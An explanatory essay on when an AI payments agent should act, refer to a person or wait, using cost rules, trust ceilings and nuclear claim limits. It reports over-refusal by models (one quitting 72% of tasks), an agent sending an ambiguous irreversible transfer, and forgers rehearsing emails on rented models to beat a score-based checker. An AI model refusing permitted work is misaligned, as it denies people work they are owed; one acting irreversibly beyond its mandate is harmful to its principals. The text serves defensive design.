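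The 10% limit applies to each request, not to the average. Suppose 1,000 refunds have an average error probability of 5%, but for 100 of them it is 40%. The owner should review those 100, because the expected loss on each is $16 without a review, and a review costs $4.

Sometimes nobody is available to review a request. The company then has to pay or refuse, and refusing a genuine request also has a cost, *W*. Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) gives the general rule for such choices. In the notation used here, the company should refuse if

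$$eL>(1-e)W,\quad\text{or}\quad e>\frac{W}{L+W}.$$

Suppose refusing a genuine $10,000 invoice would cost the company $500 in late deliveries and goodwill. Without a reviewer, the company should pay if the chance of error is below 4.8%. With a reviewer, it should pay unchecked only if that chance is at most 0.04%, refuse outright only if it is above 99.2%, and review everything in between. The limit for paying unchecked is much lower with a reviewer because review is a cheap alternative.

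### How recovery changes the threshold

The effective loss can be much smaller than the amount of the payment. Suppose 94% of the wrong payments to known supplier accounts are honest mistakes, such as paying an invoice twice, and the company gets back all but $200 of each, including the cost of its own time. The other 6% are frauds, and it recovers nothing. The effective loss on a $10,000 payment is then

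$$L=0.94\times\$200+0.06\times\$10{,}000=\$788 .$$

Fraud makes up only 6% of the errors but accounts for $600 of the $788. If the company counted only how often it got its money back, it would miss this, because it recovers the money in 94 of 100 cases.

For payments to a new account, fraud is probably a much larger share of the errors. The FBI team mentioned earlier had banks freeze 61% of the money in its cases. Even if the company got back that full 61%, it would lose $3,900.

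| Action | Effective loss | Highest acceptable error | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 refund, nothing recovered | $40 | 10% | 0.90 |
| $10,000 to a known account | $788 | 0.51% | 0.995 |
| $10,000 to a new account, 61% recovered | $3,900 | 0.10% | 0.999 |
| $10,000 to a new account, nothing recovered | $10,000 | 0.04% | 0.9996 |

The earlier table of settings gave both kinds of supplier payment a threshold of 0.995. That is about right for known accounts but too low for new ones, where only the ceiling stopped the forged request.

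### The value of waiting

So far we have assumed that a review is instant. But the supplier may not answer the phone until tomorrow, and a late payment has a cost too.

Suppose the request to pay $10,000 to a new account has a calibrated score of 0.98, so there is a 2% chance that it is forged. If it is genuine, paying a day late adds a $30 fee, and never paying costs $500, as before. Calling the supplier costs $4 and confirms whether the request is genuine. The table shows the expected cost of each choice, first if a payment on a forged request cannot be recovered, and then if the company can recover all but $100 of it.

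| Choice | Payment is gone for good | Company recovers all but $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay now | $200 | $2 |
| Never pay | $490 | $490 |
| Wait a day and call | $33 | $33 |

If the payment is permanent, waiting is by far the cheapest choice. A company that compared only "pay" with "don't pay" would pay now, because the expected cost is $200 for paying and $490 for not paying. If the company can recover nearly all the money, it should pay now and call tomorrow, even though the amount and the chance of forgery are the same.

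Two economics papers from 1974 made this point about public projects. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when people may later learn more about its value. They showed that the expected benefit of an irreversible choice must be reduced to account for the options it closes off, even if the person deciding doesn't mind risk. Henry independently reached a similar result and called it the "irreversibility effect". Someone who replaces every uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible option too often.

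With *d* for the cost of the delay to a genuine payment, waiting is better than paying now if

$$eL>c+(1-e)\,d,\quad\text{or}\quad e>\frac{c+d}{L+d}.$$

For the permanent payment, this gives a limit of 0.34%. The late fee makes the limit higher than the 0.04% for an instant review, but the 2% risk in this example is still too high. For the recoverable payment, the limit is 26%.

Waiting helps only if the company will learn something that could change its decision. If the owner calls a number from the forged email, the thief answers, and she spends $4 on the call and still loses the $10,000.

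### Why account access is different

A wrong payment of $10,000 costs at most about $10,000, but the loss from wrongly granting account access has no such limit, because the new user can then take other actions.

Suppose an intruder with access pays himself $500 a day, disguised as ordinary invoices, and the company has a 1% chance of noticing on any given day. It takes 100 days on average to notice, by which time he has taken $50,000. With *a* for the amount per day and *q* for the daily chance of detection, the expected loss before any recovery is

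$$L=\frac{a}{q}.$$

As *q* approaches zero, the loss grows until it reaches everything the company has and can borrow. The cost rule gives a threshold of 0.99992 at *q* = 1% and 0.999992 at *q* = 0.1%. So the company would have to base its threshold on a number that it doesn't know and that the intruder can change by switching off payment alerts or taking smaller amounts.

The earlier table gave access requests a threshold of 0.999, which corresponds to a loss of $4,000. With these figures, that threshold is right only if the company catches the intruder after eight days on average.

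Access can also weaken the company's other checks. If the intruder replaces a supplier's account number on file with his own, a forged invoice will pass the comparison that would have caught it. If he adds a second user, he still has access after the company removes the first.

An agent can make this mistake even when no criminal is involved. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent asked to let "Alice Smith" in for a delivery. The instruction doesn't make clear who she is, so the agent may give the wrong person access.

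### When expected loss is the wrong measure

Suppose the company makes 100 payments of $10,000 a year, each with the 0.04% chance of error that the cost rule allows. Over ten years, it can expect to lose $4,000 if it reviews none of them, and it would pay $4,000 to review them all. Under the rule, the two options are equally good. But without reviews, there is a 33% chance of at least one wrong payment in those ten years. A company with $1 million in reserve could easily absorb a $10,000 loss, but one with less than $10,000 might have to close.

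Expected loss is a good measure for a large bank, which makes so many payments that its actual losses stay close to the average. A small company may not survive long enough for its losses to average out.

One way to account for this is to value money by its logarithm, as Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738. Losing half of what one has is then equally bad at any level of wealth, and losing everything is infinitely bad. For a company with reserves *w*, the cost rule becomes

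$$e\le\frac{\ln\dfrac{w}{w-c}}{\ln\dfrac{w}{w-L}} .$$

With $100,000 in reserve, the highest acceptable error for the $10,000 payment is 0.038%, almost the same as before. With $12,000 it is 0.019%, and it falls to zero as reserves approach $10,000.

Taken literally, this would forbid any action with even the smallest chance of ruin, and no company could operate that way. The owner could decide what chance of ruin she will accept. If she accepts 1% over the 1,000 payments, each payment can have an error probability of about 0.001%, so the threshold is 0.99999. That calculation assumes errors are independent, but a forger who succeeds once may send two more invoices the same week, so a company that could survive one wrong payment might still fail.

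### Stating the required confidence in the prompt

The company could apply the cost rule in its own software or tell the model what is at stake and let it decide. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proposed something close to the second option in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They suggest that tests of language models should state a confidence target *t* in the instructions and tell the model to answer only if it is more confident than that. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model is right with probability *p*, the expected score for answering is

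$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

This is positive when *p* is above *t* and negative when it is below, so *t* is the break-even point. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 (the paper mistakenly gives 2), and 9 points for 0.9.

The cost rule applies the same scheme in dollars. Compared with sending the $10,000 payment to review, paying without review saves $4 if the payment is right and loses $9,996 if it is wrong. The loss is 2,499 times the saving, which matches the odds of being right at the required confidence of 99.96% (0.9996/0.0004).

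Kalai and colleagues made the proposal because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a guess never scores worse than admitting ignorance. They consider it impractical to base the penalty on real harm, which differs between applications and users. This is a fair objection for a general test, but a company that uses a model for one job can estimate the harm a wrong answer would do.

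A target of 0.9996 also requires a more precise estimate than many methods provide. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), for example, models rate their confidence by choosing one of ten classes, and the highest, "Almost certain", covers 0.9 to 1.0. A refund and a payment would therefore get the same rating if each just met its own threshold.

### Whether models adjust to the stakes

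*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) told models how many points they would get for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal, and asked them to score as high as possible. In the most extreme case, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so the best strategy was to refuse every question. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused between 6% and 42% of difficult science questions. When a right answer earned 8 points and a wrong one lost 1, even a random guess among the four options would gain points on average, but the models still refused 3% to 6% of the questions.

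The models were able to calculate expected value. They did so in 95 of 100 sampled answers in a pure gambling game with one prize in four boxes, but in only 4 of 100 for the science questions. In one case, a model gave its confidence as 95% but refused to answer because a wrong answer would lose 8 points, even though the expected score for answering was +0.55.

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* used one prompt to get an answer, a second to get a confidence estimate and a third to decide whether to submit the answer. With a penalty of 8 points, separating the steps raised the average score of six models on the science questions from −3.47 to −1.31, which is still below the 0 points for refusing everything. Asking for all three steps in a single prompt made almost no difference.

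These models are from 2024, but later ones had similar problems. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, with penalties from 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. On very hard questions, the models still answered almost all of them, and telling them to use their confidence to decide changed very little.

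The researchers then ignored the models' own decisions and applied the break-even rule to their stated confidence. For penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score, rescaled for the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten models improved, but none reached 0. Their stated confidence was still far too high (89% on average for Gemini 3 Flash), so a company that applies the break-even rule in its own software has to correct the confidence scores first.

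Some evidence suggests that the strongest models do respond to a stated target. Moon reports that Kalai and colleagues have since tested four frontier models, which declined more questions as the target rose. But at targets of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored lower than they would have by declining every question.

More refusals don't prove that a model is following the target. Moon tested small open models and found that adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91% at a target of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the share by 0.8 percentage points. Even when the prompt stated the probability that an answer was right, the models hardly took the target into account. If the payments company tried such a prompt and its agent referred many more requests to the owner, the company might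 wrongly conclude that the agent was accounting for the stakes, when the agent was only reacting to the wording.

### Training a model to follow a target

Earlier attempts to train models on many different targets failed. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) traces this to a step in GRPO, a common training method. GRPO has the model answer the same question several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation.

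Suppose half the answers in a group are right and half are wrong. With a penalty of 1 point, the rewards are +1 and −1, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. With a penalty of 9 points, the rewards are +1 and −9, the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives right answers +1 and wrong answers −1 in both cases, so the size of the penalty doesn't affect the training. It can matter only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know", which were rare.

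He and colleagues left out the division and scaled down the largest penalties as training went on. For a 4-billion-parameter model, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it declined from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

A 30-billion-parameter model came much closer to its accuracy targets on most tests, but on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, it still fell short by an average of 37 percentage points. Training used targets up to 0.90 and testing used targets up to 0.95, so the results can't show whether a model would meet a target of 0.9996.

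### Agents that can stop or hand over

The tests so far used questions, but an agent has to decide whether to act. Bonagiri and colleagues tested agents based on 12 models on 144 simulated tasks, including ones that involved bank transfers, smart locks and medical records. The instructions were harmless but left out something important. In one task, a user wants to move all his Bitcoin to the address in a certain note, but the note contains two addresses. An agent with no option to quit picked the first one. An agent that was allowed to quit, but not explicitly instructed to, noticed the problem and sent the money anyway. A third agent was told to quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information. It stopped and asked which address to use, because Bitcoin transfers can't be reversed.

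Across all the models, the explicit instructions raised the average safety score by 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 3, and the option to quit without those instructions raised it by 0.17. The explicit instructions lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The drop was small partly because of the grading, which could give an agent that rightly quit a risky task 2 of the 3 points for helpfulness and all 3 for safety.

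The instructions also didn't mention amounts or costs. Claude 4 Sonnet improved most, from 1.02 to 2.23, but quit 72% of the tasks. The tasks were designed to cause trouble, so it would probably quit ordinary requests less often. Still, an agent that stops whenever it can't rule out harm may refer a $40 refund as readily as a $10,000 payment. It may also miss a good forgery, because nothing in it looks ambiguous.

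*Act or Escalate?* (2026) considers both the cost of an error and the cost of a person's time. An agent makes a decision, then either carries it out or passes it to a person. The study tested eight models on tasks such as loan approval and demand forecasting, and found that they differed in how readily they escalated. If the payments company replaces its model, it therefore has to measure this tendency again, even if its costs haven't changed.

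An agent can also hand a task to a stronger model. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) treats this as a stopping problem. While the first model writes its answer, the system keeps estimating whether that model will succeed. At each step, the system either lets it continue or hands the task over, depending on how much computation is needed and how serious an error would be.

With *e*₁ and *e*₂ for the error rates of the two models and *k* for the cost of the stronger one, handing over is worthwhile if

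$$(e_1-e_2)\,L>k .$$

Suppose the stronger model costs 5 cents and lowers the error rate from 2% to 1%. For a $40 refund, it cuts expected losses by 40 cents, so the company should use it. For the unrecoverable $10,000 payment, it cuts expected losses by $100 but leaves another $100. The payment still needs the $4 review, so the company might as well skip the stronger model and call the supplier.

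## Why trust is capped for some actions whatever the score

An unrecoverable $10,000 payment needs a score of 0.9996 to go out without review. To rely on that score, the company would need evidence that payments scored 0.9996 are wrong no more than four times in 10,000, and often it can't get that evidence. People therefore set a trust ceiling at the highest confidence the available evidence can support. If an action requires more confidence than that, it needs review whatever its score.

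### The largest loss that a score can justify

In the earlier example, shared errors alone kept the error rate of agreeing models at 0.5% or more. Suppose this is the company's *error floor*, the lowest error rate that it has good reason to believe. With *e*₀ for the floor, *c* for the $4 cost of a review and *L* for the effective loss, the cost rule allows the company to skip the review only if

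$$e_0L\le c,\quad\text{or}\quad L\le\frac{c}{e_0}=\frac{\$4}{0.005}=\$800 .$$

If a wrong action would cost more than $800, a review costs less than the expected loss even at the highest score the company can justify. The decision rule gives the same result, because the ceiling is 1 − *e*₀, or 0.995, and the threshold rises above 0.995 when the effective loss exceeds $800.

The limit applies to the effective loss, not the payment amount. A $10,000 payment to a known account had an effective loss of $788, just low enough for a high score to release it. The same payment to a new account had an effective loss of $3,900 or $10,000, depending on how much the company could recover, so it always needs a review. A request for account access also always needs a review, because the possible loss has no clear maximum.

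The $800 break-even loss is based on an instant review. If the review delays a genuine payment by a day and adds a $30 late fee, the break-even loss rises to about $6,770. But payments to new accounts probably have a higher error floor than ordinary requests. With a floor of 2%, the break-even loss falls to $1,670, even with the late fee.

### What a clean record can prove

A company with no shared errors would still have an error floor, because its records are limited. Suppose it has *n* past cases of one kind and all of them were right. If the true error rate is *e* and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The company can exclude, with 95% confidence, any error rate that would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that it can't exclude is

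$$(1-e)^n=0.05,\quad\text{so}\quad e=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

because −ln 0.05 is about 3. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Error rate to be shown | Clean cases needed, 95% confidence | Clean cases needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (limit for a $40 refund) | 29 | 44 |
| 0.5% | 600 | 920 |
| 0.04% (limit for an unrecoverable $10,000) | 7,500 | 11,500 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 46,000 |

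If the company's 200 requests a month have the same mix as in an earlier example, about 198 are small refunds and two are payments to changed bank accounts. The company would have 29 clean refunds within a week, but it would need more than 300 years to reach 7,500 clean payments to changed accounts. A single error would raise the number of payments needed to about 11,900.

Even without the 95% confidence requirement, it would take a century to record enough clean payments. The requirement may be too strict, since the cost rule uses the expected error rate and not the highest plausible one. Laplace's rule of succession, a common estimate, puts the expected rate after *n* clean cases at 1/(*n* + 2). By that standard, about 2,500 clean payments would be enough.

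The company could learn more by testing its checker directly on forgeries. Suppose 2% of requests to pay a changed account are forged and the checker approves all the genuine ones. The checker could then miss about 2% of the forgeries and still keep the error rate at 0.04%. If it caught 150 test forgeries in a row, the company could be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 2%. Even a small company could collect 150 forgeries, but the result would hold only for forgeries like the ones in the test.

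### The chance that the scoring method is wrong

A good test record supports a score only if the reasoning that connects them is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, discuss this problem for catastrophic risks, such as the fear that a particle accelerator could destroy the Earth. If a report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, that figure assumes that the report's argument has no serious flaw. Let *f* be the chance that the argument is flawed, *p*₁ the probability of disaster if it is sound, and *p*₂ the probability if it is flawed. The full probability is then

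$$p=(1-f)\,p_1+f\,p_2 .$$

In their example, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is, the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The probability of disaster is then just over one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's estimate.

Now suppose a payment's score implies a 0.1% chance of error. There is a 2% chance that the scoring method doesn't work for payments of this kind, and if it doesn't, 20% of them are wrong. The chance of error is

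$$0.98\times0.001+0.02\times0.20\approx0.005,$$

or 0.5%. About four fifths of this comes from the possibility that the method has failed. Even a perfect raw score of 1 would leave an error rate of 0.4%, so a more confident model would hardly help.

The 2% and the 20% are guesses, and either would be hard to measure. But Ord and colleagues collected evidence from other fields that serious mistakes are fairly common even when people try to be careful. Journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers, according to one statistical model, if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Studies suggest that hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

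Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, and multiply the probabilities that each part is adequate. For a payment score, the theory might be that future requests resemble past ones. The model might treat three checkers as independent when they aren't. In the calculations, a programmer might apply the old AI model's temperature to a new one's scores. If each part has a 99.3% chance of being adequate, the whole method has about a 98% chance. Some calculation errors appear only in unusual cases. A bug in a widely used Java search routine went unnoticed for nine years because it affected only very large lists.

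Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about a method should raise an extremely low probability estimate, even though the true value could be lower, because nearly every alternative value is higher. For moderate probabilities the correction hardly matters. With the same 2% chance that the method is flawed and 20% error rate if it is, a stated error rate of 10% becomes 10.2%, while one of 0.1% becomes about 0.5%. That fivefold increase raises the expected loss on a $40 refund only from 4 cents to 20 cents, but on an unrecoverable $10,000 payment it raises the expected loss from $10 to $50.

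Very small stated probabilities deserve little weight. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist discussing a possible black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of a mistake in the physicist's argument must be far greater. Similarly, the difference between payment scores of 0.9999 and 0.999999 gives the owner almost no useful information.

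A second method can reduce the problem if it fails independently of the first. If it also had a 2% chance of failing, both would fail only 0.04% of the time, and the error rate in the example would fall from 0.5% to about 0.11%. But two scores calibrated on the same records could easily fail together.

### Forgers aim for high scores

A score calibrated on past requests can become inaccurate when a forger chooses the next one. Suppose 1,000 payments scored at least 0.999 last year and one of them was forged, so the score was accurate. This year, a gang learns what kind of email passes and sends nine more forgeries of that kind. Ten of the 1,009 high-scoring payments are now forged, about 1%, although the scores look the same.

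The gang can find such an email by renting the same commercial models and testing versions on them, which avoids sending the company many attempts that might attract attention. If each version independently has a 1% chance of scoring high enough, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 versions will pass. The gang then sends only that one. The company's tests on ordinary forgeries would have shown that the checker catches 99% of them.

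Rehearsing no longer helps the gang under a trust ceiling, because every email about a changed account gets a review, whatever its score. The gang may turn to refunds instead, but each successful refund is worth only $40.

### Claim limits in nuclear safety

UK nuclear regulators have faced a similar problem with software. They use *claim limits*, which cap the reliability that a plant operator may claim for a system. The regulator's guidance to its inspectors, ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), applies these limits to computers that must act when something goes wrong, for example by shutting down a reactor. Each time the computer has to act is called a *demand*.

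According to ONR, the best claim anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system is 1 failure in 10,000 demands. Without a robust justification, the operator should claim no better than about 3 failures in 10 demands. The limit also depends on how important the system is to safety, much as a trust ceiling depends on the risk class.

| Safety class | Claim that inspectors initially expect | Best claim allowed |
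|---|---|---|
| Class 1, most important | 1 failure in 10,000 | 1 failure in 10,000 |
| Class 2 | 1 failure in 100 | 1 failure in 1,000 |
| Class 3 | 1 failure in 10 | 1 failure in 100 |

An operator can't get around the limits by combining weak systems. ONR lets operators claim only about 1 failure in 10 for a group of low-integrity systems, because it is hard to know how many software faults the systems share. If their failures were independent, four systems that each fail 3 times in 10 would all fail together less than 1% of the time. ONR's *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023) extends the limit on combined claims to equipment in general. Adding backup systems doesn't raise the permissible claim indefinitely, and operators have to set a cut-off for failures with a common cause.

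An aviation incident shows why some actions need a trust ceiling whatever the score. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes an Airbus A330 that landed in Taipei in June 2020. All three of its primary flight control computers failed at almost the same moment, and the plane lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The crew braked by hand and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had been through more than 8.7 million flight cycles without any other known failure of this type. That record was good evidence that failures were rare, but it couldn't show that the other two computers would keep working when one failed.

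If a plant needs several different systems for its most important safety functions and one of them uses a computer, ONR expects at least one of the others to work without one. The Sizewell B reactor needed protection that would fail no more than once in 10 million demands. Its designers combined a computer-based system, claimed to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, with a simple hardwired system, claimed to fail no more than once in 10,000. They could justify multiplying the two figures because the hardwired system was so simple and so different from the other. Despite much research, ONR considers it an open question whether anyone can show that two complex computer systems are independent enough to justify the same calculation. It may accept such a pair after a special case-by-case assessment.

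The guidance also includes the zero-failure bound. To support a claim of 1 failure in 10,000 with 99% confidence, a system has to pass about 46,000 tests without a failure. Supporting the same claim as a best estimate, with 50% confidence, takes about 7,000. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) reports that each test of the Sizewell B computer system took about five minutes, so 46,000 tests would take 160 days of continuous testing.

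The tests must also be a random sample of realistic demands, in the right proportions, and no test may affect another. The system must start each test in the same state and have the same configuration as in normal use, so a model update restarts the payments company's count. Someone must know the right answer in every test, which company records often can't provide because a forgery that nobody noticed is recorded as a success. Even when a system passes, ONR treats the result only as supporting evidence and relies mainly on how the developers built the software and on independent checks of the product.

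### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

The nuclear limits are a precedent for capping confidence, but the figure of 1 in 10,000 doesn't carry over to payments, because ONR chose it for systems whose failure could release large amounts of radioactive material. Nothing suggests that today's agents meet this standard, but if the payments agent did, the break-even loss would be $40,000 and the owner could stop reviewing $10,000 payments.

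A claim limit also restricts only what the operator can assert before the plant starts. The computer can still shut down the reactor without approval, because an emergency shutdown can't wait. A trust ceiling delays the action itself, which makes it unsuitable for emergencies but causes little trouble for supplier payments, since they can usually go out later the same day.

In other ways, the comparison is too favourable to AI agents. According to Littlewood and colleagues, engineers understand well which demands a reactor safety system can face and how often each occurs. The payments company has no such list, and it faces forgers who look for weaknesses in the software, which a reactor's physical processes don't do. The nuclear guidance covers deliberate attacks separately, under cyber security. For the most important systems, regulators also expect specialists to analyse the source code.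 A company that rents a language model can't do anything comparable, and its provider may replace the model next month.

In 1998, Littlewood and colleagues advised against using neural networks in high-integrity systems, because the networks' behaviour can be unpredictable and people can't readily validate their recommendations. Neural networks have become much more capable since then, but the company still has to validate the model's decisions, and greater capability doesn't make that much easier when a forger supplies the evidence.

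A phone call to the supplier can serve as the non-computer system because it doesn't depend on the models or the email. But the person who makes the call is much less reliable than a hardwired circuit, as a later section explains.

### Calibrated probabilities instead of ceilings

If a score is properly calibrated, it already takes every kind of error into account, so it might seem that the company only needs the cost rule. In principle this is right. The $800 limit itself comes from the cost rule. To allow for a 2% chance that the method fails and is then right only 80% of the time, the company could replace each score *s* with

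$$s'=0.98\,s+0.02\times0.80 .$$

No corrected score could then exceed 0.996, so the cost rule would send every action with an effective loss above $1,000 to review without anyone having to set a separate ceiling.

But the company can't get the 2% and the 80% by calibrating on past cases, because those cases may be misleading. Ord and colleagues point out that no argument can fully account for the chance that it is flawed, since that requires another argument at a higher level. Someone has to make this judgement outside the scoring method, and a ceiling is a simple way to record it. The owner can read and question a line that caps trust in payments to changed accounts at 0.95 more easily than a correction inside a formula. For account access, even a calibrated probability isn't enough, because the cost rule also needs a figure for the loss.

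The opposite worry is that this reasoning would forbid almost anything, because if a small chance of a hidden flaw can stop an action, someone could stop any action by imagining a large enough loss. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which discusses the risks of advanced AI, argues that the problem doesn't apply there because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Much the same is true for the payments company, since an error rate of 0.5% isn't tiny, the possible loss is an ordinary $10,000, and the ceiling requires only a $4 check.

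### The cost of capping accurate systems

Littlewood and colleagues accept that some systems are probably much better than anyone can prove, and a ceiling wastes part of these systems' accuracy. Some aircraft software, for example, had run for years in hundreds of planes without a failure. But people have to decide whether to rely on a system before it has built up a record like that, and a good record for earlier systems is only weak evidence about a new one.

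Suppose an agent's true error rate on unrecoverable $10,000 payments is only 0.01%. The expected loss is $1 per payment, so a $4 review wastes $3. If the true rate is 0.5%, the expected loss is $50 and the review saves $46. A company that considers only these two rates should therefore skip the review only if it is at least 94% sure that the lower rate is the true one.

Delays make the objection much stronger. If each review also causes a $30 late fee, it wastes about $33 with the accurate agent and saves about $16 with the other one. The company should then skip the review if it is at least 33% sure that the agent is accurate. A company whose reviews take a day therefore has a good reason to speed them up before introducing strict ceilings.

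Ceilings can also outlast the reasons for them. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) accepts that better software engineering could one day justify a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000. But the limit dates from a 1991 judgement by the UK's nuclear inspectors and was unchanged in the 2023 guidance. A lower failure rate may have remained just as difficult to prove, or a cautious regulator may have had little reason to revisit the number. A company could easily leave its own ceilings unchanged for as long if nobody has the job of reviewing them.

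### Whether the number is arbitrary

The nuclear limit is partly a matter of judgement. Littlewood and colleagues explain that the inspectors considered 1 failure in 100,000 but decided that the techniques of the time couldn't demonstrate it in practice, which left 1 in 10,000 as the natural limit. Nobody derived that figure from a formula, and inspectors with different experience might have chosen 1 in 5,000.

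*Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that risk management can't avoid imprecise and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. If the payments company sets no ceiling, it is choosing to accept whatever error rate the score implies, and it has no better evidence for that rate than for a ceiling.

The exact figure also often makes no difference. The table shows whether a high enough score could release each payment at different error floors, assuming reviews are instant and cost $4 each.

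| Error floor | Break-even loss | $40 refund | $10,000, known account ($788 effective loss) | $10,000, new account, 61% recovered | $10,000, new account, nothing recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $400 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 0.5% | $800 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 0.1% | $4,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.01% | $40,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Any floor from 0.1% to 1% gives the same answer for refunds and for unrecoverable payments to new accounts, but the choice of floor matters for the other two. The ordinary supplier payment is the closest case, because a floor of 0.51% would send all such payments to review. The company should focus on measuring the error rate for these payments. It also has more cases to measure, since it pays its regular suppliers far more often than it changes their bank details.

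### Other meanings of "trust ceiling"

"Trust ceiling" doesn't seem to have a standard definition. The nearest established term is the claim limit from nuclear safety, and recent writing on AI uses "trust ceiling" in several other ways.

tianpan.co's *Trust Ceilings* (2026) uses it for the greatest autonomy that a product's users, its field and the cost of mistakes will allow. As evidence, the post cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, a programming agent. New users let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and this rises above 40% after roughly 750 sessions. A ceiling of this kind describes what people are willing to permit, so it can rise as they get used to a system, whether or not the system has become safer. williamtp, in *The Trust Ceiling*, means a limit on how widely businesses will adopt AI while it remains unreliable. The author runs a company, UnlikelyAI,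 that is working on a remedy.

Microsoft's *Trust ceiling propagation for delegated agents* (2026) applies the term "trust ceiling" to agents that create other agents. In its AgentMesh system, each agent has a trust score from 0 to 1,000, and a new agent used to start at 500. An agent with a score of 300 could create a helper with more trust than its own, and the helper could reach 1,000 through good behaviour. Microsoft now limits the helper's score to that of the agent that created it. The payments company would need a similar rule if its agent could create others. It would also need ceilings for classes of action, because an agent with a high score could still pass that score on to a helper that changes bank details.

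Some designs have no ceiling of either kind in their scoring tiers. In a scheme AWS describes, an agent moves up a tier if its score stays high enough for a whole assessment period, and moves down at once if its safety score falls too low. An agent that scores 91 to 100 gets full access, and people check its actions only afterwards. If the payments company used these tiers alone, its agent could earn full access by handling thousands of $40 refunds correctly, then add a new user to the company's account without anyone checking first.

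## Sorting actions into risk classes, and the limits now in use

The company has to judge each action by its possible effects, however good the agent's record is. Otherwise, an agent could earn access rights through a good record of paying refunds. Five facts are enough to classify most actions: the amount, how much of it the company could recover, whether the recipient is new, what else the action makes possible, and whose property it affects.

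### What determines the class

The amount is the easiest of these to check, but it can be a misleading measure of risk. The effective loss on a $10,000 payment depends heavily on whether the account is already on file, and a request for account access has no amount.

European payment law also treats known and new recipients differently. Banks and other payment providers normally have to apply *strong customer authentication*, which requires at least two of three kinds of proof: something the payer knows (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) or a physical feature (such as a fingerprint). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets a provider skip this check when the payer sends money to someone on their list of trusted payees, but not when they create or change the list. The payments company can apply the same rule to its supplier file. Editing the file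 moves no money, but it determines where later payments go, so it needs a stricter class than the payments themselves.

Ownership matters because it determines who bears the loss. If the agent pays an invoice twice, the company loses its own money, and the owner can decide how much of that risk to accept. But if it cancels the wrong customer's order, the loss falls on someone who never accepted the risk. The cost rule leaves out that loss unless the owner adds it to *L*, and she may have no idea how much a missed delivery hurts the customer.

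The company could sort its agent's actions into six classes.

| Class | Example | Reason | Can a high score release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and drafting | Looking up an invoice | Nothing leaves the company, and anyone can delete a draft | Yes |
| Small refund | $40 back to the card the customer used | The loss is small, and the money goes to someone who paid before | Yes |
| Payment to an account on file | $10,000 for an open invoice | Most errors are honest mistakes that the supplier will correct | Yes |
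| Payment to a new or changed account, any amount | The supplier's "new bank" email | Fraud is more likely and recovery is uncertain | No |
| Change to someone else's property | Cancelling a customer's order | The loss falls on an outsider, and the company may be unable to reverse it | No |
| Change to access or payment controls | A new user, an edited supplier file, a higher limit | It allows further actions, so the loss has no clear maximum | No |

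If a request fits more than one class, the strictest applies. For example, an email might ask the agent to correct a supplier's bank details and then pay an invoice. By the time the agent reaches the payment, the new account is on file, so the payment alone would look routine.

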